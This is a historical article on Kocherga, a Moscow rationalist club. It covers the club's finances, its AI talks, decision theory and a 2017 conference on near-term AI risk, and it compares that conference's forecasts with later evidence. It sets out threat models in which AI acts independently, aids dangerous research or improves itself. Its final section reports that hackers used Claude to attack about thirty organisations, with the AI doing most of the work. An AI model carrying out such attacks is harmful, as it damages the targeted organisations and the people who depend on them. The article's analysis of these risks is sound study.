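# AI alignment talks at Kocherga, the Moscow rationalist club

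## What Kocherga was, from its opening to its closure

Kocherga (Кочерга, Russian for "fireplace poker") was an anti-café in Moscow that members of the city's LessWrong community opened in September 2015 and ran until the COVID pandemic. An anti-café charges visitors for the time they spend there and provides drinks, snacks and events for free. LessWrong is an English-language forum on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who have gathered around it in many cities call themselves rationalists. Their common reading is the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that worked on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Talks on AI therefore fit naturally at Kocherga, though the club mainly taught and practiced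 clear thinking.

Most of what an outsider can learn about the club comes from the programmer Vyacheslav "Slava" Matyukhin, one of its two founders. His fullest account, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (Matyukhin, 2018), dates from August 2018. In it he described the club's first three years to English-speaking rationalists and asked them for money. He was open about seeking donations and about the club's losses and failures, but the attendance and income figures are his own, and nobody seems to have checked them.

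### The Moscow community before 2015

Matyukhin dates the first activity to 2011 and 2012, before he joined, and credits it to the forum user Yuu and to Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on threats to human survival. Yuu's *We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)* (2013) begins slightly later, in May 2012, when a handful of people met in a Subway restaurant to discuss a website of Russian translations of the Sequences. By autumn, eight to ten people were coming to each meeting, and Yuu had begun to push for exercises as well as theory. One exercise was calibration, in which people state how confident they are in each answer and then check whether they are right as often as they expected.

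Matyukhin joined in January 2013. He worked at Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and could get the group a room there. *Moscow: Applied Rationality* (2013) already gave the company's address for a meetup on 19 January. In a forum post in *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*, he counted eight people at his first meetup. They discussed the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) and how to bring up rationality at a dentists' conference.

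The group grew fast once it had a proper room. By Matyukhin's count, attendance rose from 8–10 people at the start of 2013 to 30 or 40, and sometimes 50, by the middle of 2014. *Moscow meet up* (2014) announced talks for 22 June on nootropics (drugs taken to sharpen thinking) and extraterrestrial intelligence, followed by a round of Fallacymania, a game members had invented in which players spot logical fallacies. Meetups began at two in the afternoon and sometimes ran into the night. The group also began filming its meetings in these years.

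At the end of 2014, several key members left. Matyukhin mentions "some drama" without elaborating. The quarrel also ended the group's first serious attempt at a workshop modelled on those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organisation that teaches techniques for reasoning and for acting on one's decisions. Around this time, Matyukhin and Pion Gaibaryan began to plan a permanent home for the community.

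### The opening and the rooms

Gaibaryan had taken a master's degree in philosophical anthropology at Moscow's HSE University in 2015, then started and given up a doctorate, according to the biography in HSE University's *Pion Gaibaryan*. In an interview from the club's early years, HSE University's *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, she called Kocherga "more of an ideological institution with the elements of a business project". Matyukhin paid for the opening and most of the losses that followed with a stock option bonus from Yandex, worth somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000. The club's name refers to a 1946 meeting in Cambridge at which, by some accounts, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein brandished a poker at Karl Popper.

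The founders rented four rooms in the semi-basement of an apartment house. The Lecture Room, at 50 square metres, seated 20 people comfortably and 30 to 40 with crowding. The GEB Room's decoration was based on *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on mathematics, art and music. A third room already had Chinese-style wallpaper, so the founders named it the Chinese Room, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language. They hung powerful lamps for light therapy in the smallest room, the Summer Room, because many visitors suffered from depression, Gaibaryan told HSE University.

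She and Matyukhin designed much of the place for shy people. Visitors could wear badges showing whether they wanted to be disturbed. Club members earned "yudcoins", an internal currency jokingly named after Yudkowsky, which they could spend on small discounts. Yudcoins were older than the club. The group had tried several times to run a prediction market, lost interest each time, and fallen back on tokens (pasta tubes, buttons, rubber bands) that two people could use to bet on their beliefs.

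### What went on there

According to Matyukhin's summary on the forum, Kocherga had a modest programme in 2016. Sundays rotated between LessWrong meetups, beginners' lectures and meetups on effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to find how to do the most good). There was a rationality practice session on Fridays, a new reading group for the Sequences on Mondays, and a games night once a month.

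By the summer of 2018 the club was holding 40 to 50 public events a month. Some drew three to five people and the larger ones 20 to 30. A typical week, according to Matyukhin, had a session on premortems (imagining that a plan has failed and asking why), a mathematics seminar on combinatorics, practice in nonviolent communication, the Sequences reading club, a couple of outside speakers and the Sunday meetup, where one topic was rival theories of rational decision. The best-attended regular event, with about 20 people every week, was street epistemology, a method of asking people why they hold their beliefs without arguing against them. Members had started it without Matyukhin, and he had handed several other events over to volunteers.

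All this brought in about 1,000 visits a month. The number of different visitors is less clear. Club cards identified at least 150, but many visitors had no card, and some came only to work at a table. The larger Russian-speaking community around the club had more than 1,500 registered members in its online chat, 150 of them active in a given week, and held regular meetups in Saint Petersburg and Yekaterinburg.

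The founders' original aim was to run workshops. Matyukhin and his colleagues built a curriculum from forum posts about CFAR's techniques and the underlying research, without having attended a CFAR workshop. When he obtained CFAR's handbook in the winter before the report, he found that the two programmes covered the same topics and did not contradict each other. The standard course lasted two days. Participants learned to break a goal down into the motives behind it, to attach a planned action to a trigger, and to work through an inner conflict as a dialogue between two beliefs. The course also covered expected utility (weighing each outcome by its probability) and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

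Each workshop took 6 to 15 people. Matyukhin gives a total of 15 workshops and courses since 2016, with more than 150 graduates, but his year-by-year list adds up to 18, excluding corporate sessions. Either count gives an average of about ten graduates. The price was 20,000 rubles ($320), which he had doubled that year without a significant drop in sales.

### Why the club lost money

Matyukhin published an itemised budget, in dollars a month:

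| Costs | | Revenue | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 | Time fees | 5,000–5,500 |
| Receptionists and a manager | 1,700 | Workshops and training | 1,500–3,500 |
| Matyukhin's living expenses | 1,000 | | |
| Taxes | 900 | | |
| Tea, coffee, cookies and other supplies | 800 | | |
| Repairs and purchases | 500 | | |
| Cleaning | 300 | | |
| **Total** | **about 8,700** | **Total, by his estimate** | **6,000–9,000** |

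The club covered its costs in a very good month, but it lost money in most months, and he put the usual loss at $1,000 to $3,000. The loss would have been a little larger if the club had paid a normal salary to Matyukhin, who had worked there full time since 2015 and received only $1,000 a month to live on.

The trouble was that Kocherga's hourly price was too low. It charged 2.5 rubles (about $0.04) a minute, or $2.40 an hour, while Matyukhin reckoned that an ordinary café takes about $10 an hour from each customer. Both compete for the same premises, so rents settle at a level that ordinary cafés can pay. Kocherga could hardly raise its fee much in that market. When The Moscow Times (2016) reviewed the city's anti-cafés, it listed the Wooden Door, the first of them, as still among the cheapest at 2 rubles a minute, the same rate Kocherga had charged in its early years.

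A thousand visits brought in $5,000 to $5,500, so the average visitor stayed a little over two hours and paid a little over $5, while each visit cost the club $8.70. To cover its costs from time fees alone, the club would have needed 1,600 to 1,750 visits a month, or 53 to 58 a day, but it was getting about 33 a day. Gaibaryan had seen this problem early on. She told HSE University that the club needed 50 visitors a day to cover monthly costs of 300,000 rubles, and she called the venture an "anti-business".

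Workshops made up part of the difference. A weekend workshop with ten people paying full price brought in $3,200, as much as 600 ordinary visits. In a month when teaching earned $2,500, the middle of Matyukhin's range, the club needed about 1,200 visits to break even. It was still short of that, but July 2018 was its best month to date, and losses had roughly halved in a year. Matyukhin thought the club could break even within months, but said he had believed the same in each of the two previous years and no longer trusted his own forecasts.

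By then his savings were nearly gone. He had enough cash for two or three months at most, a year-to-year lease, and a landlord who was trying to sell the premises.

### The dispute over focus

Matyukhin says that people urged him dozens of times to put on events about art, history or public speaking, or to host music jams. They argued that more people would come and that the club might then avoid closing for the sake of such obscure interests. Some of them also felt excluded from the existing programme because they did not understand the mathematics.

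They were asking for what other anti-cafés already offered. The Moscow Times (2013) had described the city's anti-cafés as hubs for arts and crafts classes, lectures, workshops and board games. It quoted the founder of the Wooden Door, who compared them to the Pioneers' Palaces, the Soviet clubs for children's hobbies. So there was real demand for such activities, but Kocherga had to compete for it.

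Matyukhin thought popular events would draw people with typical tastes, who would ask for more of the same until Kocherga gradually became an ordinary anti-café. The right people would see from an odd programme that the place was for them. He wanted what rationalists call a Schelling fence, a line fixed in advance because each small step past it would seem harmless at the time. He would refuse outsiders who wanted to run art classes, poetry evenings or yoga, though he might make an exception for a known member of the community. He accepted that he would lose visitors and income, but he thought the alternative was to end up like other anti-cafés he had seen, which survived by cutting prices and packing their rooms with high-school students playing video games.

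The club made some concessions to a wider audience. It bought two PlayStation consoles after avoiding them for a long time, and it regularly invited well-known science popularisers, some of whose listeners later joined the community. Matyukhin at first wanted a small, "cult-like" following, but he conceded in 2018 that he had become somewhat more inclusive.

It is hard to tell from the accounts who was right. The objectors' case survives only in Matyukhin's paraphrase, and the club never tried the broader programme for long enough to compare revenue. Matyukhin did not think the narrow focus was the main cause of the deficit. He argued that Moscow was large and the club had not come close to running out of people who would like it as it was. The premises also weaken the objectors' case. The largest room held 40 people at most, and the air conditioning was barely tolerable and drew more complaints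 whenever the club filled up. A new system would have cost $5,000, which the club did not have. People who came for music might not have come back. However, the club needed only a few hundred more visits a month, and a few popular evenings might have supplied them without changing its character.

### Books, Zoom and the end

A more suitable crowd arrived that autumn. Russian readers had crowdfunded a printed translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's novel about a Harry Potter who thinks like a scientist. The campaign's organisers later reported in prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"* that it had raised 11 million rubles, a record for Russian crowdfunding. Kocherga was the main pick-up point in Moscow and handed about 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. Most of them knew little about the community beyond the novel.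 Matyukhin therefore designed a leaflet about the club, rationality and effective altruism to go with each set, as he described in *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019). Readers liked it. Even so, the club was short of money in February 2019, and two applications to effective altruist funders had failed.

Matyukhin told the researcher Nuño Sempere that a $50,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future, then kept the club going until 2020 (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). When the pandemic closed the club's rooms, the founders moved everything to Zoom. In 2021 Matyukhin reported 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations, and some paid courses. That is 35 to 50 events a month, about as many as the basement had held at its busiest, and the club was now covering its own costs.

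The online club lasted about two years. Matyukhin left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and he described the project as "mostly dead since then". About six years after the 2018 report, a reader asked in a comment on it whether Kocherga was still active. Matyukhin replied that he and his colleagues had shut down the last of the chats and archived the website a few months earlier. He said he sometimes thought of writing a post-mortem but was not sure he ever would.

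## AI on the club's programme, and what was recorded

Most of the surviving information about Kocherga's programme comes from short notices that its organisers posted on LessWrong. The reading club's notes and a few remarks in interviews add a little. Together, these sources record eight events on AI or on theory that MIRI's researchers were working on, two of them from the summer before the club opened.

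| Date | Place | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2015 | Yandex | Alexey Turchin | Possible AI scenarios |
| 19 July 2015 | Yandex | Not named | Löb's theorem |
| Probably autumn 2015 | Kocherga | Alexey Turchin | Global risks |
| Probably 2016 | Kocherga | Sasha Mishura | Free will and robots |
| 8 January 2017 | Kocherga | Not named | Timeless decision theory |
| 14 October 2017 | Kocherga | Sergey Shegurin, Alexey Turchin, Jonathan Yan | Near-term AI risk (a conference) |
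| By August 2018 | Kocherga | Not named | Evidential and causal decision theory |
| 28 February 2022 | Online | Not named | The Sequences, ending with friendly AI |

For the 2015 talks and the January 2017 meetup only the plans survive, so a speaker may have cancelled or changed the subject.

### The talks

In the early summer of 2015 most members wanted fewer lectures and more activities. The organisers therefore planned only one talk for 14 June, according to the *Moscow* notice for that day. Turchin was to present a roadmap of possible AI scenarios, friendly and unfriendly. (In Yudkowsky's usage, a friendly AI is one whose goals are good for people.) Soon after the group moved into Kocherga, Turchin was on the programme again with a roadmap of global risks. He is the only person on the list twice. Gaibaryan told HSE University that he sometimes spoke at the club and had helped to form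 it.

Mishura was a postgraduate at HSE who worked on the philosophy of mind. Gaibaryan invited him to talk about free will and robots and remembered the evening as "pretty fun". The talk was probably closer to academic philosophy than to alignment.

The July 2015 talk is a borderline case. The notice, *Regular Moscow meetup* (2015), has Löb's theorem in its title but doesn't mention AI. The theorem is a result in mathematical logic which implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. MIRI's researchers cared about this because an AI might design its own successor. If both reason in the same formal system, the AI cannot prove that its successor's conclusions will be correct, so it seems to have no formal grounds for trusting it. Members who followed MIRI's work would have known the connection. At the same meetup Gaibaryan and another member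 ran a regular study group on dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how people's knowledge changes as they receive new information.

### The reading club and the effective altruists

The Sequences club probably gave members their most regular contact with ideas about AI, though it took a while to reach them. The club read *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the six-volume collection of Yudkowsky's essays. The notes on the first volume, Kocherga's *Карта и территория* ("Map and Territory"), cover the planning fallacy, the tendency to think an event is likely because examples come easily to mind, and whether evidence can refute a religion. In one entry, the note-taker recalls an argument at the club over whether Professor Quirrell, a character in HPMOR, ought to rule the world, and calls it a broken belief that he should even if he killed a lot of idiots, as some people there had agreed.

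Most of Yudkowsky's essays on AI come later in the book. The third volume has one on why a machine that grants wishes literally would be dangerous, and the fifth has others on how much would be lost if an AI's values differed slightly from human ones. The club kept notes on all six volumes.

The club also read individual essays, and its *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong") has notes on sessions from August 2020 to February 2022. Several sessions were on the blogger Scott Alexander's writing about civility and debate. In December 2021 the members read Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, but the essays were about guilt and caring about strangers. One member suggested that Soares had written the series to help people face existential risk without breaking down. The last entry is the outline of a lecture on the whole book, dated 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine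 began. Most of the outline is about biases and how to find one's own badly supported beliefs. Its final topics are how to put knowledge into an AI's head and how to create a friendly AI. The only remark there is that it would be naive to expect an AI to come along and put everything in order.

Effective altruism was another way into the subject. The meetup organiser planned a talk on effective altruism for 2 August 2015 (*Regular Moscow meetup*, 2015), and the *Moscow* notice for 24 April 2016 lists criticism of the movement as a topic. Jason, who wrote up a conversation with Matyukhin for the Effective Altruism Forum, put the usual attendance at the club's effective altruism meetings and talks at 5 to 10 people. Only a few people had become regularly involved.

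In a comment on *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin recalled that the introductory talks soon went stale, so he and others formed a core team of five or six people. AI was one of the things they disagreed about. Those who thought AI safety was the one true cause mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science, discuss utilitarianism and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or a similar organisation. Others thought people could do useful work without being hardcore rationalists, and that the group should perhaps take up local causes. The team had no agreed purpose and not enough time, and it fizzled out.

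### Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories

Two of the eight events were about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted that the player will take only that box. Otherwise it is empty.

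Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats a choice as evidence. For each option, the player asks how likely each outcome is, given that they choose that option:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So a player who follows EDT takes one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

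Causal decision theory (CDT) judges a choice only by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the player can no longer change that. If *p* is the chance that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Defenders of CDT admit that players who take one box usually leave richer. They reply that the predictor has set out to reward people for choosing badly, and that a player who takes both boxes would have left with even less by taking one.

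Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which the player would get the million, but not every correlation would count as a reason to act. His proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), starts from how the predictor is so often right. Suppose the predictor runs a model of the player's reasoning. The same computation then runs twice, first in the model and later in the player's head, and nearly always gives the same answer. A player who follows TDT chooses as if deciding the answer in both places. If the answer is "one box", the predictor very probably got that answer too and put the million in. The player therefore takes one box, as under EDT, but for a different reason.

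The smoking lesion problem shows the difference. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer, that cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that smoking gives $1,000 worth of pleasure. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is −$799,000 and that of abstaining is −$100,000, so the person should abstain. That seems absurd, since giving up a harmless pleasure cannot remove a lesion. Under CDT the person smokes, because the chance of having the lesion is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000. Under TDT the person smokes too, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the answer that reasoning gives to "should I smoke?" has no effect on who has the lesion.

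| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke |
| TDT | One box | Smoke |

Some defenders of EDT dispute its row of the table. They argue that the lesion works through a desire to smoke, which a reflective person can notice before deciding. Once the person accounts for that desire, the choice gives no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also permits smoking. TDT requires the player to consider what would follow if a computation gave a different output. But the output of a fixed computation is a mathematical fact, and there is no generally accepted account of what would be true if such a fact were different. It is also unclear how closely the predictor's model must resemble the player's reasoning for the two to count as one computation.

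MIRI's researchers thought that software would make situations like Newcomb's problem common, because people and other programs can predict what an AI will do by reading its code or running a copy of it. Two copies of one program might meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Copies that use CDT treat each other's move as fixed and betray each other, while copies that use TDT cooperate.

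Self-modification gave MIRI a second reason. An AI that follows CDT and expects to face predictors in future would earn more if it became a system that takes one box. Rewriting itself now would influence those later predictions, so under CDT it should do so. Engineers who built an AI to follow CDT might therefore end up with one that reasoned differently. MIRI wanted to understand such cases before anyone built a very capable system. Most alignment researchers now train and test neural networks and have seldom needed a solution to Newcomb's problem, so whether these two meetups count as alignment work depends partly on what one thinks of MIRI's approach.

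### How much of the programme was about AI

AI took up a small part of the programme, even counting decision theory. Ten notices for meetups at Kocherga between its opening and January 2017 list topics, usually about three each. Of these roughly thirty topics, only Turchin's talk on global risks and the session on TDT concerned AI. Most of the rest were reasoning exercises, games and general philosophy. *Moscow meetup* (2016) listed practice with reference classes, or judging a case by how similar cases turned out. The *Moscow* notice for 15 May 2016 included rough numerical estimation and expected utility theory, the one for 17 July included the philosophy of Ernst Mach, and the one for 9 October included rival foundations for probability.

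The proportion was probably no higher in 2018. The club held 45 events that June, so if one Sunday meetup a month had been about AI, it would have made up about 2% of the programme. Counting every session of the weekly Sequences club as well would raise the figure to about 11%, which is too high because so much of the reading was about human error. The paid workshops had no class on AI.

These are rough figures, because the notices are far from complete. The organiser sometimes skipped them to avoid writing everything in both Russian and English. By 2018 outside speakers were giving one or two talks a week, which the club advertised on Facebook, the Russian social network VK and the ticketing site Timepad. Mishura's talk is on the list only because Gaibaryan mentioned it in an interview, and there may well have been others like it. But a great many AI talks would have to be missing for AI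 to have been a main subject of the club. The AI safety meetups that Matyukhin mentioned in 2018 were in Saint Petersburg, where Alexey Ivanov organised them.

### The recordings

Matyukhin mentions the filming that began at the Yandex meetups in 2013 and 2014 in a single line of his report, and doesn't say what the group recorded or where it put the videos. The organisers of the October 2017 conference promised a video broadcast on Facebook and said they would upload the English presentations to a Facebook group called "Near-term AI safety", according to *Mini-conference “Near-term AI safety”* (2017).

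Searches turn up no YouTube channel, VK page or video from Kocherga, so no one can confirm that any AI lecture was recorded or how long it ran. The club did not run LessWrong.ru, which was mainly a library of translated essays. In a comment under Jason's post, Matyukhin said that the man who maintained the site and a public VK page had stopped coming to meetups some years earlier.

Much of the written programme has gone too. From January 2016 the forum notices gave little more than a title and a link to the full schedule on Hackpad, an online notebook service that closed in 2017. The *Moscow* notice for 29 January 2017 listed no topics for an "unconference", a meeting without the usual structure, and referred readers to Facebook and VK for details. These gaps are probably why no one is named for the session on TDT three weeks earlier.

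One recorded conversation about AI safety survives from a Russian LessWrong meetup, but it took place in Saint Petersburg. A representative of the Russian effective altruists interviewed Vardanian (2025), an engineer who works on AI infrastructure, at a 2018 meetup on the ITMO University campus, shortly before a summer school on AI alignment in Prague. The recording was later posted on VK, and Vardanian has since published a machine translation with notes on how the ideas had aged by 2025.

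## The October 2017 conference: could AI cause a catastrophe within ten years?

On Saturday 14 October 2017 Kocherga held a conference called "Near-term AI safety", the only event on its known programme that was wholly about the danger from AI. According to the schedule in *Mini-conference “Near-term AI safety”*, Sergey Shegurin spoke first, at three in the afternoon, on whether anyone could create a human-level AI in the next ten years. At four Turchin, who had already presented his roadmap of global risks at the club, spoke on the risk from AI over the same ten years, before the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in practically every field). At five Jonathan Yan spoke by Skype from Hong Kong, in English, on recent progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A discussion followed.

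The three talks cost a visitor 400 rubles at the club's usual rate. The organisers' notice links to the slides and to YouTube videos of all three talks, an exception to the general lack of recordings from the club. None of the titles suggested that AGI was far off, and Yan described it in the title as "nearer than you think".

### The argument in the announcement

The organisers argued in three steps:

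1. AI had developed much faster in the previous five years, thanks to neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of connections).
2. If those trends continued, AI near the human level might appear in five to ten years, which means between October 2022 and October 2027.
3. There was a significant probability that this would lead to a global catastrophe.

Few people in the field would have disputed the first step. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers from May and June 2016. In it, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the reverse. The median career was six years, so most of them were comparing the neural network boom with the few years before it.

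The second step is weaker than it sounds, because it is only a claim about what may happen if a trend holds, and the organisers didn't define "near-human". They gave the least support for the third step, which needed it most. Their announcement includes no number and no explanation of how a merely near-human AI could do so much damage.

### Catastrophe without superintelligence

About a year after the conference, Turchin offered an explanation in a paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. The talk may have differed from the paper, but both cover the same topic, and Turchin thanks Yan in the paper for discussing it.

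In the paper, Turchin calls an AI dangerous if it is powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, whether or not it has general intelligence. Such an AI might still lack some human abilities or fail to pass for a person in conversation. He describes several ways an AI could create this risk. It might act independently on the internet and outperform people at most tasks. It might have no aims of its own but help people with dangerous research, for example in biotechnology, or make existing weapons more effective. Or it might speed up AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one. Turchin thought this last possibility the most important and saw an early sign of it in AutoML, a Google system that searched for good designs for other learning systems. But it fits the title of his talk least well, because the process would probably end in superintelligence.

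He also argued that people preparing for AI risk should plan for the earliest plausible date. An engineer needs to know how soon a bridge might collapse, and the date by which it has a 50% chance of collapsing is not much use. Similarly, safety work that is ready only by the median date for AGI has a 50% chance of being too late.

Taken literally, the "earliest possible date" is no help, because there is some tiny chance of AGI tomorrow (Turchin put it at 0.003%). He therefore drew a line at a cumulative probability of 5%. As he read the 2016 survey, the researchers' forecasts rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2017:

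- Time to reach 5%: 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4 years, or 2021
- Probability by 2027: 10 × 1.25 = 12.5%

A survey that estimated human-level AI was decades away also put the chance of it arriving within the conference's ten years at about one in eight. Turchin chose the 5% threshold himself and defended it by comparison with the risk of nuclear war, which he put at around 1% a year.

### The trends he extrapolated

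Turchin did not rely on the survey alone. He thought many measures of neural network performance had doubled every year since 2012, and that on some important tasks they were five to ten doublings short of the human level. Machine translation was one of his examples. Between 2014 and 2017 the best systems rose from 37 to 41 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, while professional translators score about 50. At that pace the remaining nine points would take almost seven years, until about 2024. (He wrote 2023.)

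The networks were also getting larger. Google's largest grew from one billion connections in 2012 to 130 billion in 2016. The human brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses, and Turchin expected a network with 100 trillion connections around 2024.

Turchin thought hardware was already no obstacle in 2017. Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. He settled on 10¹⁶, the bottom of the range in which the median estimate fell, and calculated that a company could buy that much computing power for $2 million in 2018.

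He thought that surprises upset technological trends about once a decade, so one could expect the trends to last a few years but not ten or twenty. He concluded that the evidence was good enough to justify worrying about dangerous AI in the coming decade, but not to be sure that anyone would build it.

### The case for doubt

Most researchers expected a much longer wait. Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave it a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years,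 and to do publishable mathematical research in 43.

They were also fairly relaxed about the outcome. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 70% agreed that his argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

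These figures give a rough estimate of how likely the average expert would find the third step of the organisers' argument. A 12.5% chance of such AI by 2027, times a 5% chance that it turns out extremely badly, is about 0.6%. This assumes that early AI is no more dangerous than late AI, which Turchin would have rejected because early AI leaves less time for safety work. Still, the result is consistent with the view of the sceptic Tobias Baumann, whom Turchin cites as putting the chance of dangerous AI within a decade below 1%. Whether 0.6% is "significant" depends on the stakes, and most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

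There were also good reasons to distrust the extrapolations. OpenAI had found that the computing power used to train the largest networks was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Turchin thought spending on hardware could still grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If chips improved slowly, that would sustain the trend for only two or three years. He was counting on specialised chips to keep the trend going.

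A trend in one quantity may also be a poor guide to another. A network with as many connections as the brain has synapses might not be able to do what a brain does, and a high score for recognising images doesn't show that a machine can plan a project.

The weakest part of the paper extrapolates from world history. Turchin used several curves on which change accelerates until it becomes infinitely fast at a specific date. One of them had given 2004. He adjusted its last data points to fit what had actually happened and got 2024. Adjusting the data this way makes the method hard to disprove, because a failed prediction can be replaced with a later date.

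The survey is not solid evidence for the sceptics either. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues asked another group logically much the same question, when machines could do every occupation, and the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. They also mention a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. So anyone who rejected Turchin's trend lines had no obviously better method.

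### Did the trend last?

On the whole it did. The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes about half the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) collected the results up to the spring of 2026:

| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
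| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

Each of the first three steps multiplies the length by eight to ten, or a doubling about every four months. Turchin's yearly doubling looks slow by comparison, although the two measure different things, and succeeding half the time is a low standard for real work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and were also becoming harder to measure.

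Turchin was right about the direction but often wrong about the details. No leading model was known to have close to 100 trillion connections in 2024. He expected chips that imitate neurons to take over from about 2019, but they did not. In a list of promising ideas, his paper has one line on Google's work on networks using attention, a way for a network to weigh the parts of a text against each other. That work was the most important advance, and nearly all large language models since then have used attention.

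The researchers' forecasts have moved towards the organisers'. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that almost 3,000 researchers, surveyed in 2023, put the 50% date at 2047, fourteen years earlier than the date from the 2016 survey. The 2016 forecasts for mathematics were far too cautious. By 2026 AI had solved famous open problems that the respondents would have expected to take decades, although the survey's milestone for mathematical research also requires AI to choose its own theorems and to prove such results routinely.

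They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil still listed robots doing laundry at roughly human speed among his predictions for 2027.

Opinion has also shifted sharply in a short time, which is a reason not to put much weight on any one forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

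### How near is near-human?

The 2016 survey used the strictest definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which machines had to be better and cheaper than people at every task, including physical ones. Machines have not come close to that. In an earlier survey, which Grace and colleagues used as a starting point, a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. Turchin's definition was looser still, since an AI had to do most human work but didn't have to match people in everything.

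In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) used a definition of AGI suited to today's software: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs taken as a whole. He judged that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model in November 2026, "almost" met the definition. He called it jagged because it still fell well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

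The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the employee standard.

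One likely reason is that models don't learn on the job as people do. Patel made this criticism for a year and a half, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he said he still thinks this shortcoming limits what models can do at work.

An attendee's forecast of near-human AI on a computer by October 2027 would now look mostly right, but progress would have to be very fast over the remaining ten months to produce machines that could replace most workers by then.

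### Does danger need superintelligence?

No AI has caused a global catastrophe, and the third step of the argument remains the least tested. But there is now evidence that AI well short of superintelligence can do harm with little human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done most of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Because people chose the targets, this is closer to Turchin's AI that makes existing weapons more effective than to one that acts independently. The damage was also far below the scale he feared.

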